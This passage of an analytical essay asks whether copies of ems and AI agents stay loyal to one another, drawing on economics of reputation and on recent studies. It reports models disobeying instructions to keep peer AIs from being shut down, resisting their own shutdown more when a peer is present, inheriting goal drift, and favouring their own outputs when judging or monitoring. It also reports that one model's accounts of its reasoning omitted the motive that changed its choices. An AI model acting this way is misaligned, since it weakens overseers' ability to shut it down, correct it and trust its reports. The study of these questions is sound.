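A clan might try to keep the knowledge without the drift by replacing its copies every day and having each new one read its predecessor's notes. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar handover in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told models to maximise a fund's profits, while sending them a stream of messages urging them to cut emissions instead. All the models except the weak GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for thirty steps. The researchers then had the stronger models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, with the record of its drift in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though they had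 kept to the goal on their own, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to making profits. A fresh copy may therefore pick up drift from its predecessor's notes, so a clan would have to check the notes as well as the copy.

### Why generosity might fade before trade does

Ems would also tend to drift because a human brain learns from rewards. Suppose one copy of the lawyer gives up her evening to help another finish a brief. If the help is worth more than the evening, the original would have approved. But the helper experiences only the lost evening, because the benefit goes to the other copy. Each favour therefore slightly discourages her from doing another, even if she still believes copies ought to help each other.

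Let $v$ be the weight that a copy gives to another copy's gain compared with her own. She helps when

$$vb > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the other copy and $c$ is the cost to herself. At the moment of copying, a generous lawyer might have $v = 1$. If every unreturned favour lowers $v$ by 1%, it falls to about a half after seventy favours. She will then help only when the benefit is more than twice the cost, which is how Hamilton's rule treats a sister.

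A deal does not depend on $v$. If she gives up this evening in exchange for one next week, she experiences both the loss and the return, and learns that dealing with her copies benefits her. She also knows them well enough that she needs to do little to check up on them. Long-lived copies could therefore lose most of their altruism and still be excellent business partners, much as Hanson expected.

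This fading is not inevitable. Many people enjoy helping, and a clan could praise its helpers or pay them, although payment turns the favour into a deal. Resetting copies daily would also prevent it, because the effect of repeated favours could not build up from one day to the next. An AI model whose weights stay fixed while it works does not learn from rewards in this way, but a developer could produce the same effect by training a model on rewards that each copy earned for itself.

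### Daily resets or months of learning

How much a clan loses by resetting its members depends on what they would have learned. Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, followed workers who install car windscreens and found that output was 53% higher after a year on the job than at the start. Some of that gain may have come from greater effort. Shaw and Lazear expected learning to take longer in more complex work. Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved quickly in their first few months but not noticeably after the first six months.

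Suppose a clan runs 1,000 lawyers. A beginner produces 100 units of work a day, and a year's experience raises that to 153, the same gain as for the windscreen installers. If all the lawyers check standard leases, the clan can train just one copy for a year, save her, and start a thousand copies from that state every morning, each producing 153 units from her first day. Forgetting each day's leases doesn't make the copies worse at the job, so the resets reduce productivity very little, if at all.

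Suppose each lawyer serves a different company, and the extra 53 units come from knowing that company's people and history. Resetting everyone to a common state brings them all back to 100. The clan loses about 35% of what experienced members would produce, so daily resets are worthwhile only if disloyalty would lose it even more.

The clan could instead save each specialist after her first year and restart her from that state. This would preserve her knowledge and prevent further drift, but it would also preserve any drift that had already happened. The clan would therefore have to test a thousand different minds. Suppose each mind has to pass the test with the unguarded client account 10,000 times, and each trial lasts an hour. Testing the lease checkers then takes 10,000 hours in total, or ten hours per member, while testing the specialists takes 10,000 hours each, more than a year of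 running without a break. Shorter trials or direct inspection of the software would reduce the work for both groups, but testing the specialists would still take a thousand times as much work. The clan would also have to test them again whenever it let them learn more.

Uniform work does not completely remove the problem. When the law on leases changes, the clan will need to train and test a new template. Shulman warned that fierce competition could force clans to adopt alterations that raised productivity but risked insanity or changed values. A clan could then drift from one template to the next, even if no copy lived for more than a day.

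Animals offer a possible compromise. Many begin each generation as a single cell. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that if a selfish mutation gets into that cell, every cell of the new body will carry it. The mutation then has no cooperative cells to exploit, so selection works against it. Early in development, some animals also set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, so mutations in the rest of the body die with it. A clan could likewise let specialists learn for years but make new members only from a protected template.

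*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae. Those that set aside their reproductive cells early had more types of cell for their size, a pattern that came mainly from animals. Lineages that always start from a single cell did not tend to have more cells or more types of cell. The researchers could not tell whether reduced conflict explained the result, but it at least suggests that a protected template is compatible with a lot of specialisation. A clan's specialists could still become disloyal during their careers, though. The clan would also lose what they had learned when those careers ended, which was Hanson's original complaint.

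### Which clans would stay united

Hanson's point about scale applies differently to copies than to families, because a family's members become less closely related as it grows, while the millionth copy of a saved state is as close to the first as the second was. Large-scale cooperation also doesn't always require kinship. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports that these ants form huge supercolonies in the United States, in which workers from the same nest are on average no more related than strangers. In the ants' native range, relatedness within nests is between 0.29 and 0.86. The supercolonies may be an evolutionary dead end, since selfish behaviour should eventually spread in them, and no ant species lives only in supercolonies.

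Size probably affects a copy clan's unity mainly because a larger clan does more kinds of work. A million lease checkers who restart every morning could be more united than a hundred specialists after ten years. Hanson partly conceded this in a note he added to his post. He expected all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of the same intensely trained em, and thought they would therefore agree on values more easily and coordinate "a bit better". He saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

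"A bit" seems too weak for lease checkers who were the same person that morning. But Hanson is probably right that the copies most likely to act as one are those that share a recent trained state, which may be a small part of the clan. The tax lawyers and divorce lawyers would still remember the same childhood, but they would deal with each other mostly by contract.

Hanson's spurs would have hardly any time to drift from the em they split from, since some work for only a few minutes, according to *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), Fortnow's review of the book. But they inherit any drift that em has already gone through, so the spurs of two estranged specialists would also start out estranged.

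AI models that begin each conversation without memory are like the lease checkers, and agents that keep notes for months are like the company specialists. Customers will often want the specialists, for example when a company needs a lawyer who remembers last year's dispute.

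## Do today's AI models favour copies of themselves?

Some models favour their copies, but changing one word in the description of a copy can remove the preference. Some models treat unrelated AIs, or people, as well as they treat their copies.

A model is loyal to its copies if it treats them better than a different model that is just as useful to it, and loyal to AIs in general if it treats an AI better than a person in the same position. In an experiment without these comparisons, a model that is kind to everyone will look loyal.

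### Paying for a copy to survive

After OpenAI agents helped one another to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Perrault and Wilder wanted a way to find out why agents cooperate. In their simulation, each instance pays 10 credits of upkeep a round and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. A model chooses between two packages of work, each of which sets how much the model and one other AI will earn.

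Suppose the model has 9 credits and the other AI has 20. One package pays the model 1 credit and the other AI nothing, so the model ends the round on zero and survives. The other package pays the model nothing and the other AI 10,000 credits, so the model falls to −1 and shuts down permanently. When the balances are reversed, the model can either take 100 credits for itself or let the other AI have the 1 credit it needs to survive.

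Two milder choices measured everyday generosity. The model could give up credits so that the other AI received 40, or take on work it usually avoids so that the other AI had more of the work it likes. (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol preferred rote data labelling to tutoring.) A model might give another AI credits to advance a goal they share. Work the other AI likes is less useful for advancing other goals, so Perrault and Wilder treat giving it away as better evidence that a model cares about the other AI for its own sake.

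The prompts described the other AI in seven ways. This is what Sol did when the other AI would not learn of its choice:

| The other AI | Did Sol value its credits as highly as its own? | Did Sol shut down so that it could earn 10,000? | Did Sol let it shut down to earn 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's "own continuation" | Yes | Often | Often |
| "A fork" of Sol | Yes | Almost never | Less often |
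| Same weights, different history | No | Almost never | Less often |
| Different weights and history | No | Almost never | Less often |
| Different weights, similar goals | Yes | Almost never | Less often |
| Different weights, similar capabilities | No | Almost never | Often |
| Unknown family, spends its spare credits on video games | No | Almost never | Less often |

The continuation and the fork differed only in name. The prompt described each as an instance with the same weights and context, "including your present choice". Yet Sol would often accept its own shutdown for a continuation and almost never for a fork. Since the practical benefits were the same, Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol's choice depended partly on how close the other AI seemed. The word "continuation" may also have suggested that shutting down would not really be the end.

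Sol was also willing to let its continuation shut down for 100 credits. It seems to have cared about the pair's total earnings and very little about which of the two survived. Shulman's superorganisms would need members like that. But a clan could hardly depend on an attitude that disappears when a prompt uses the word "fork", because whoever writes the prompts could switch it on or off.

Perrault and Wilder then told Sol that future partners would be able to see its choices. Sol gave other AIs more credits and more of the agreeable tasks, presumably to earn a good reputation or a favour in return, but it did not become more willing to shut itself down. In another setting, they told Sol that the simulation was an evaluation used in training, and that each model's reward was the credits it accumulated, averaged over many runs. Helping copies is a good policy under that rule, because a copy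 will probably make the same choice when the positions are reversed. Sol instead became more selfish towards almost everyone, although it still put some value on credits for its continuation and for a model with similar goals, and still gave its continuation some of the better tasks.

GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, behaved much like Sol. It was somewhat reluctant to let any of the other AIs shut down. It was about as reluctant when its choices were private as when they were public, so a wish for a good reputation does not explain the reluctance. In the evaluation setting, like Sol, it became less cooperative with everyone, including its copies.

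Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own, shut itself down so that they could continue, refused to profit from their shutdown and almost always accepted the worse tasks. The main exception was the AI that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let be shut down. Telling Fable that its choices were public made little difference. So in the ordinary setting, Fable treated copies of itself very well, but no better than it would have treated an unrelated model.

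In one experiment, Fable favoured copies only when the prompt described average scores over many runs. It then valued credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models. It also became more willing to let those copies, or a model with similar goals, shut down in exchange for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as an attempt to raise the total earned by the models most likely to choose as Fable did.

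The results come from a plainly artificial world, and the models sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test or simulation. GLM did so in 19% of a sample of its ordinary responses and 46% of those from the evaluation setting, compared with 4% and 29% for Fable. Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses. Fable's apparent willingness to shut down for its continuation when choices were public is based on only five answers, because it refused the other 43 requests. Sol's summaries of its own reasoning often omitted the motive that seemed to have changed its behaviour, so asking a model whether it favours its copies is less reliable than observing its choices.

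Perrault and Wilder themselves doubt that these results would carry over to new settings, because current models' behaviour changes so readily with the framing. They expect future models to have more settled attitudes, since developers want agents that can work for long periods as something like employees.

### Playing against yourself

An earlier experiment also found that the instructions mattered more than the copying. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so a player who contributes $C$ when the two contribute $T$ in total earns

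$$(10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

Each point contributed returns 0.8 to the giver and 0.8 to the other player. A player maximising only its own score should therefore contribute nothing, although each would earn 16 points a round if both contributed everything and only 10 if neither contributed.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. The prompt told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. Some prompts also told the model to put the common good first, and others to put its own score first. The table shows the average change in points contributed per round when models were told they faced themselves rather than another AI agent, in games where both players had the same instructions. The number before each arrow comes from the original prompts and the number after it from a second run with reworded prompts.

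| Model | Common good first | No such instruction | Own score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 → −0.47 | +0.51 → +0.30 | +2.98 → +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 → −0.26 | +0.47 → +0.18 | +3.25 → +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 → +0.35 | +0.19 → −0.17 | +1.96 → −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 → −0.08 | +0.11 → −0.40 | +2.64 → −0.63 |

With the original prompts, selfish models gave their supposed copies two to three points more than they gave a stranger, while public-spirited models gave their supposed copies less. (One passage in the paper reports a fall for the selfish pairs, but its table and conclusion show a rise.) Long and Teplica are not sure why, but they suggest that the public-spirited models may have become wary of defection, since models sometimes remarked that their opponent could reason as well as they could.

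The effects shrank in the second run, and some reversed. Long and Teplica had reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons, and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, so it is hard to know which change was responsible. The repetition may have mattered, since in one of the original games Sonnet 4 wrote a complaint about reading "the SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and about playing itself.

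Because no model had actually faced itself in either run, Long and Teplica ran a third study in which four real copies of one model played together. Only some prompts told the models this, so the study measured the effect of knowing about the other copies. Public-spirited copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew, the opposite of what Sonnet 4 had done with its supposed copy. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also gave more, selfish copies of Llama 4 gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. A clan's founder could not predict from these results whether telling members about each other would help.

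Newer models respond more consistently when a prompt tells them how similar the other player is. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, with the other player's similarity given as a score from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven trials out of ten, and stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

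The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. As the similarity score rose, they argued more often like Hofstadter's superrational players, in up to 96% of cases. That sort of cooperation is not limited to copies. Kundu and colleagues cite another experiment in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason alike, not on whether the two were the same model. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they tended to rate it as very high. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise.

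Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues offer a theory that helps to explain why. Let $b$ be the probability that each of the other players will follow if one player changes strategy, $n$ the number of players, and $R$ the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. If all the players share a strategy and none of them wants to change it, each is guaranteed to earn within

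$$R\,(1 - b^{\,n-1})$$

of what they would earn from the best strategy they could share. For two copies with $b$ at 99%, the shortfall is at most 1% of $R$. For a thousand copies it could be more than 99.99%, which makes the guarantee worthless, so size is as much of a problem here as in Wolf's button game.

### Copies, other AIs and people

Models will also protect another AI because they have worked with it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models on routine tasks in which following the instructions would lead to another AI's shutdown. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions to protect the other AI, though nobody had asked them to protect it. The rates reached 99% when the models had a record of good cooperation with the other AI. In one scenario, Gemini 3 Flash protected such a peer in 99.7%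 of trials, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Models protected hostile or uncooperative peers less, but still did so to some degree.

The researchers varied the history between the two AIs. A copy that has been a bad colleague might therefore get less protection than a stranger that has been a good one. The experiment alone cannot show how much protection a shared origin would add, because that would require comparing a copy and a different model with equally good records.

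The researchers mentioned "something resembling AI solidarity" as one possible explanation (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). They also suggested that models might be imitating human behaviour or have a general aversion to harming other agents. The team stressed in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that "peer-preservation" describes what the models did and does not imply consciousness or intent.

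*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, makes solidarity among AIs look less likely. Some trials kept the history the same but replaced the threatened AI with a human employee, who would be fired if the model gave a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so apparent loyalty to AIs may be reluctance to harm any colleague. With about 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and history, the replication could have missed a small extra loyalty to AIs. It confirmed that models protect good colleagues more, but some of its rates were quite different from the original ones, with a gap of more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash.

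Other evidence suggests that models do distinguish between AIs and people in some situations. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models went along with a majority opinion. They did so 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about who was in the majority, and 17.4% of the time when the majority consisted of AIs and the prompt contrasted them with humans. When the majority came from the model's own family and the prompt contrasted it with another family, the rate was 16.4%. Ten of the twelve models went along more often with their own family than with an unidentified majority, but the overall increase was not statistically significant. Sharing a family thus had no larger effect than being an AI, and both effects were small.

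Having a peer can also make a model harder to shut down. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang asked models to make decisions that could lead to their own shutdown. GPT-4o protected itself 1% of the time when the prompt did not mention a peer and 43% of the time when it did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. In the Berkeley experiments that Kahn describes, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, its peer would "lose its partner". Affection between copies might make each less willing to be shut down, which would be a problem for a clan that wants to replace its members every evening. Sol's concern for the total, by contrast, made it more willing.

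### Recognising a copy

Today's agents seem to rely on labels to tell who their copies are. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. The agents in each family ran the same model, so each family was a small copy clan. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others, and the group succeeded if at least three-quarters of the votes went to one candidate within 20 rounds. Agents gained nothing from having a leader from their own family.

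The group split along family lines when the agents could see which family the others belonged to, but copies did not stick together when this was hidden. Del Giudice and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that an agent running one company's model might carry the name of another's, and the agents formed factions according to the false names. Labels that were just colours also produced factions. Across the leader election and a game about whom to exclude, factions appeared in all 24 experiments with family labels, true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 without them. The labels also lowered the success rate in the cooperative tasks from 96% to 81%.

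So sharing weights had no noticeable effect until someone announced it. A false announcement also had an effect, which means an outsider could join such a clan by carrying its label.

A shared label alone produces little favouritism when agents must give up something themselves. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share points over ten rounds. When agents lost nothing by giving, the names alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism. When they had to give up their own points, this fell to about 2 out of 10. In that case, favouritism depended on the agents' experience. It grew over successive rounds, and agents extended it to strangers with the same label. But after reading histories in which their group had shared fairly, all fifteen models showed almost no favouritism, and after reading histories of favouring the other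 group, they favoured outsiders too.

This suggests that loyalty within a clan of such agents would be partly a custom. The first copies of the lawyer to work together might set an example that millions of later copies follow, and an employer could choose which examples those later copies see.

### Marking a copy's work

A copy of the lawyer might approve another copy's contract without wanting to collude, because she would have written it the same way. Models that grade answers do something similar. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, without being told who wrote them. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%, although it should have increased the bias if loyalty were the cause.

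Self-preference is easy to overestimate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a strong model which prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. Comparing its rankings with those of outside judges, as the medical study did, removes much of this problem. A model could also favour text because it finds it predictable. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found some self-preference among the most predictable texts, which was clear for computer code but very slight for health questions. The bias was stronger when the judge identified itself, rightly or wrongly, as the writer. This need not reflect loyalty, because the texts a model recognises are probably also the ones most typical of its preferences.

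It is less clear whether models favour their relatives. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models judged the work of smaller models from their own families. Gemma gave its relative a win rate 3.8% higher than the other judges did, and Llama 2.6% higher, but Qwen gave its relative a win rate 2.8% lower. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own outputs, and 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models also showed favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that used several leading models as judges, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that function like themselves. If this similarity is the main cause of favouritism,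 a model might favour a copy that fine-tuning has changed a great deal less than a rival company's model that functions similarly.

Models show the same leniency when they check whether actions are safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models were most lenient towards actions they had just produced, and less so towards the actions of other models or of people. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' actions will therefore think it stricter than it is. A copy clan's client should test the checker on contracts that the same lawyer drafted and that contain known mistakes, or hire a checker from a different clan.

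## Why would a clan discipline a member to protect its name?

Hanson expected clans to police their members to protect a shared reputation. A copy who cheats keeps the gain, while the other members bear nearly all of the loss. Economists have studied the same conflict of interest in firms, whose employees also share a reputation.

### One theft, a million suspects

Suppose a copy of the lawyer steals from a client's account, and a second client has to decide whether to go on trusting a different copy. Before the theft, he thought there was a 1% chance that the clan was of a thieving type, whose members steal in 10% of tempting cases. Otherwise it was of an ordinary type, whose members steal in 0.1% of them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is dealing with the thieving type is now

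$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.50$$

He used to expect a theft in about one tempting case in 500, but he should now expect one in about every 20. A second theft would raise the chance that he is dealing with the thieving type to 99%.

The lawyer's copies all started with the same character, so what one of them does is evidence about the rest. When a clerk at a human law firm steals, clients learn mainly about that clerk, because the other clerks have characters of their own.

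The jump to 50% assumes that the client had seen little of the clan before. If he had already seen its members resist a hundred temptations to steal, he would have put the chance that the clan was the thieving type at about 3 in 10 million, and one theft would raise it only to about 3 in 100,000. A long clean record therefore protects a clan from suspicion, but mostly about temptations like those it has already faced. Copies from one saved state tend to react alike, so even if a million of them leave petty cash alone, that is poor evidence of what any of them would do with a fortune.

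Buyers can penalize a whole group for one member's misconduct even when its members have a much weaker link than shared descent. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal of 2015, buyers valued other German carmakers' cars at \$2,057 less on average, and those carmakers' annual sales fell by 34.6%, according to *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023).

Tirole (1993) argues in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* that a group has a reputation of its own only when outsiders can see its members' records imperfectly. Clients could ignore the clan if they knew everything each lawyer had done, but a lawyer would have no reason to behave well if nobody could find out anything about her. Copies fit the theory unusually well, because a spur that began work this morning has no record of its own and clients can judge it only by the clan's. In the published version, Tirole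 (1996) derives group stereotypes from a group's history and not from any trait its members share, whereas a copy clan has both a history and shared traits.

### What it takes to keep a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts in which all buyers learn when a firm cheats. A firm that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of anything whose quality buyers cannot check in advance. They showed that if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm will always cheat despite this threat, because those future sales would bring it no profit. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check.

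A seller stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost that cheating would lose the seller more in future premiums than it would gain. Klein and Leffler found the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths, physicians and lawyers earned more because people had to trust them.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. Let $c$ be the cost of good work, $c_0$ the cost of the worst work that a seller can get away with, and $r$ the interest rate per period. A seller who "milks" its reputation saves $c - c_0$ once and then loses the premium for ever. To make that unattractive, the price has to be

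$$p = c + r\,(c - c_0)$$

Suppose a lawyer reviews one contract a month, a careful review costs 10 credits and a careless one 4, and the interest rate is 1% a month. The premium then has to be 0.06 credits, since 0.06 a month for ever is worth the 6 credits she could save today. Shapiro's formulas for slower or less certain detection give much larger figures:

| When clients discover a careless review | Premium needed per contract |
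|---|---|
| Always, by the next month | 0.06 |
| With a 10% chance each month | 0.60 |
| After a year | 0.76 |
| After ten years | 13.80 |

A mistake in a will may stay hidden for decades, so a lawyer who drafts wills would have to charge more than twice her costs before clients could rely on her concern for her reputation.

A clan's size could make it either more or less honest. Klein and Leffler note that when a firm is large, people who exchange news are more likely to have bought from it, so it has less time to cheat before other customers find out. This should help to keep a clan honest if everybody has hired copies of the same lawyer. But a firm that decides to cheat will also sell as much as it can before it loses its customers. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a high enough price premium can still deter it, provided that cheating would not add more than 20 times its honest output.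 A factory can rarely expand that much, but a clan might be able to by making millions of copies of its lawyers, if it could find enough hardware and clients.

### What the thief loses

Suppose each of a clan's million copies earns 2 credits a month above its running costs because buyers trust the clan's name. The clan has a long clean record, so buyers would respond to a theft by cutting this trust premium by only 1% for a year. One copy has a chance to steal 50 credits.

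If she steals, every copy loses 0.02 credits a month, or 0.24 over the year, and the clan as a whole loses 240,000. The thief gains 50 credits and loses 0.24, so a copy who thinks only of herself will steal. Even if buyers stopped paying the premium altogether for a year, she would lose 24 credits and still come out 26 ahead. The clan therefore easily meets Klein and Leffler's condition for honesty, but its member does not. It would make sense for the clan to spend up to 240,000 credits to prevent a theft that earns the thief 50.

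Very little loyalty would be enough to stop her. She would leave the money alone if she gave the other copies' losses just 1/4,800 of the weight of her own. At the rate supposed earlier, where each unreturned favour lowers a copy's concern for the others by 1%, her concern would fall from full to that level after about 840 unreturned favours. But a loss of a quarter of a credit for each of a million copies she doesn't know may not feel to her like a loss of 240,000. Almost every copy would also have to resist, because if the effects of thefts add up, a hundred thieves stealing 5,000 credits in total would wipe out the year's premium, costing the clan 24 million.

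Franchises have a similar problem. The owner of one restaurant in a chain can save money by skimping on cleaning, while the chain bears most of the damage to its brand. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, argues that the contracts solve this by giving the franchisee a stream of premiums that makes it worth her while to keep to the agreement, rather than by specifying some measure of good performance.

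A clan could likewise let members keep their premiums and expel those who steal. A copy who expects to work for another five years would earn 120 credits in premiums over that time, so she won't steal the 50 credits if she thinks the chance of getting caught is above 42%. If she has less than 25 months of work left, even certain expulsion would not deter her. A spur earns only about 0.07 credits of premium in its day of work, so it has almost nothing to lose. The clan might hold back part of each member's pay until she retires, and charge a spur's thefts to the em it split from.

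The clan can also make copies less sure that a temptation is real. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasionally enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. An em in an unusual situation, such as finding a client account unguarded, would then suspect a simulation, and he thinks this would make ems especially loyal in such situations.

*Sustaining Group Reputation* reports an experiment in which the threat of punishment by their own group was enough to discourage people from behaving badly. Subjects played a trust game with randomly changing partners who knew only which group the subject belonged to. Some groups could share information about what their members had done, and some could punish their own members. The subjects were ordinary people in a laboratory, not near-identical minds, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any forecast about clans.

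### Firing a copy

Tirole modelled a firm as a workers' cooperative. Some workers always do good work, some never do, and opportunists do it only when it benefits them. Customers see the firm's average quality but not who made what, so the firm has to punish bad work itself, by firing any worker it catches.

Firing protects a firm by removing workers who never do good work and by deterring opportunists. In a copy clan, only deterrence is likely to help, because if a lawyer is fired for stealing, her replacement has the same character. The exception is when the lawyer's own experiences led her to steal, because her replacement won't have had them. If the weakness was in the original, the clan has to retrain the state it copies from or keep its members away from client accounts.

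Even fear of punishment may not deter today's AI agents. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. An agent with a record of its punishment in its context may write something contrite, but it loses the lesson when that context is gone. Disciplining such a clan therefore means retraining the model or removing some of its permissions. The developer can do both, and has a motive to do so because it owns the brand.

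### Why a bad name lasts

In Tirole's model, the same workers under the same rules can end up with a good name or a bad one. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance each period of catching a worker who has ever cheated, and a worker gives the next period 90% of the weight of this one, partly because he might leave anyway. Then an opportunist prefers careful work as long as the effort costs him less than about 47% of his pay. Say the effort costs 3 credits. If customers expect good work and pay 10, his limit is 4.7, so he works carefully and they get what they expected. If they expect bad work and pay 5, his limit is 2.4, so he cheats and they again get what they expected.

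One bad period can permanently move a group from the good outcome to the bad one. Suppose lax management tempts all the opportunists to cheat for a single period. Their records are now dirty, so they have less to lose by cheating again. New workers arrive with clean records, but outsiders can't tell them from the older workers. Honesty earns the newcomers little, so they cheat too, and the next generation faces the same suspicion. Tirole calls this the "original sin of their elders". It happens when members leave so slowly that newcomers aren't willing to stay honest until the suspicion fades, and in that case a short crackdown has no lasting effect.

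Tirole thought that a firm in this position could recover only by firing everybody, including the honest workers, if it could afford to. A clan can do the equivalent more cheaply by ending all its lawyers and starting again from a state saved before the trouble began, though it would lose everything they had learned since. This would help only if the fault came from experience after that date and buyers believed that the clan had restarted. A clan with a good name therefore has more to protect than next year's premium, since it may never get the name back.

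### Clans with no premium to lose

A clan whose members earn exactly a subsistence wage has no trust premium to lose, so by Klein and Leffler's reasoning it would cheat whenever it could. Hanson expects most wage premiums to disappear, so that ems who are paid at all are paid about the same.

They do allow that a firm without profits may still have something to lose if it has spent money that it can recover only from future customers. Training a copy is such an expense, but renting its hardware by the hour is not, because the rent stops when the work does. If a million copied lawyers share the cost of training, though, each has very little at stake, and a dishonest one could quickly steal more than that.

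The remaining threat is that buyers will go elsewhere and the clan will run fewer copies. This is serious for a clan at subsistence, which has no spare income to absorb a fall in price. If buyers will pay it only 99% of what they pay its rivals, its members can no longer cover their rent. Shulman expected less productive ems to fail in the same way.

This gives a clan a reason to guard its name if its members care how many of them there will be. Competition should also favour clans that guard their names, whatever their members care about, but only after careless clans have shrunk. Neither effect restrains a member who cares only about her own money. Hanson warned in *Shulman On Superorgs* that finding and removing differences in values might be quite expensive, and a clan without a surplus has little money to pay for the search.

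However, pay might not fall all the way to subsistence in trades that depend on trust. In Shapiro's model, the premium survives even though anybody may enter the market, because a new seller has to offer good work at the price of bad work until buyers know its quality. In the contract review example, the seller loses 6 credits on the first review and then earns 0.06 a month, which is just the interest on those 6 credits. It makes no more than a normal return over its whole career, but once it has a reputation it always has something to lose. So we would expect subsistence pay for work that buyers can check on the spot, and somewhat more for looking after their money. This is consistent with Hanson's estimate that wages will fall to within a factor of four of hardware costs.

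A clan could also stake profits from one trade on its honesty in another. Rasmusen (2012) shows that a firm can extend its reputation across products like this only if it has a monopoly in at least one of them. It may then be able to promise high quality at a lower price than competitive firms can, and take over their market. If the lawyer's clan had a monopoly in patent law, it might also become the cheapest trustworthy accountant. Clients would get honest accounts, but the clan would gain power over one market after another.

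### Hiding an offence instead of preventing it

The theft of 50 credits costs the clan 240,000 only if buyers hear about it. If the clan can keep nine out of ten thefts secret at little expense, the expected loss from each falls to 24,000, and the clan would pay no more than that to prevent one. It might repay the client, terminate the thief and tell nobody. That client would be no worse off, and other copies would still have a reason not to steal. But everyone else would judge the clan by a record that omits most of its thefts.

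Members may hide things from the clan too. Tirole remarks that corrupt officials are slow to denounce each other, because the accused might expose the accuser in return. They also prefer corrupt successors, who will not make them look bad. A clan that relies on its lawyers to report one another could therefore receive the fewest reports from its worst offices.

A clan runs a greater risk of exposure with each theft it hides. If each hidden theft has a 5% chance of coming out, a clan that has hidden fifty has a 92% chance that at least one will. Buyers would then learn that the clan had known and kept quiet, and they could not blame that on one copy's lapse.

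Hanson also describes a world in which secrets would be hard to keep. Ems could save an archive copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, and would record what they saw and heard. Investigators could consult an archived copy to learn what a suspect had known and intended. Police could send a spur, a short-lived copy, to read private files, report only the violations it found, and then end. How much this helps depends on who holds the archives and whose mind the spur was copied from. A clan that keeps its own records and supplies its own police could still hide a lot.

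Buyers who know this can make it expensive for a clan to hide careless work. In the example above, a clan needs a premium of only 0.06 credits per contract to be believable if its careless work always comes to light, but 0.60 if it gets caught a tenth of the time. An honest clan that opens its files to outside inspectors can therefore offer the same assurance at a lower price, and buyers have reason to suspect a clan that refuses.

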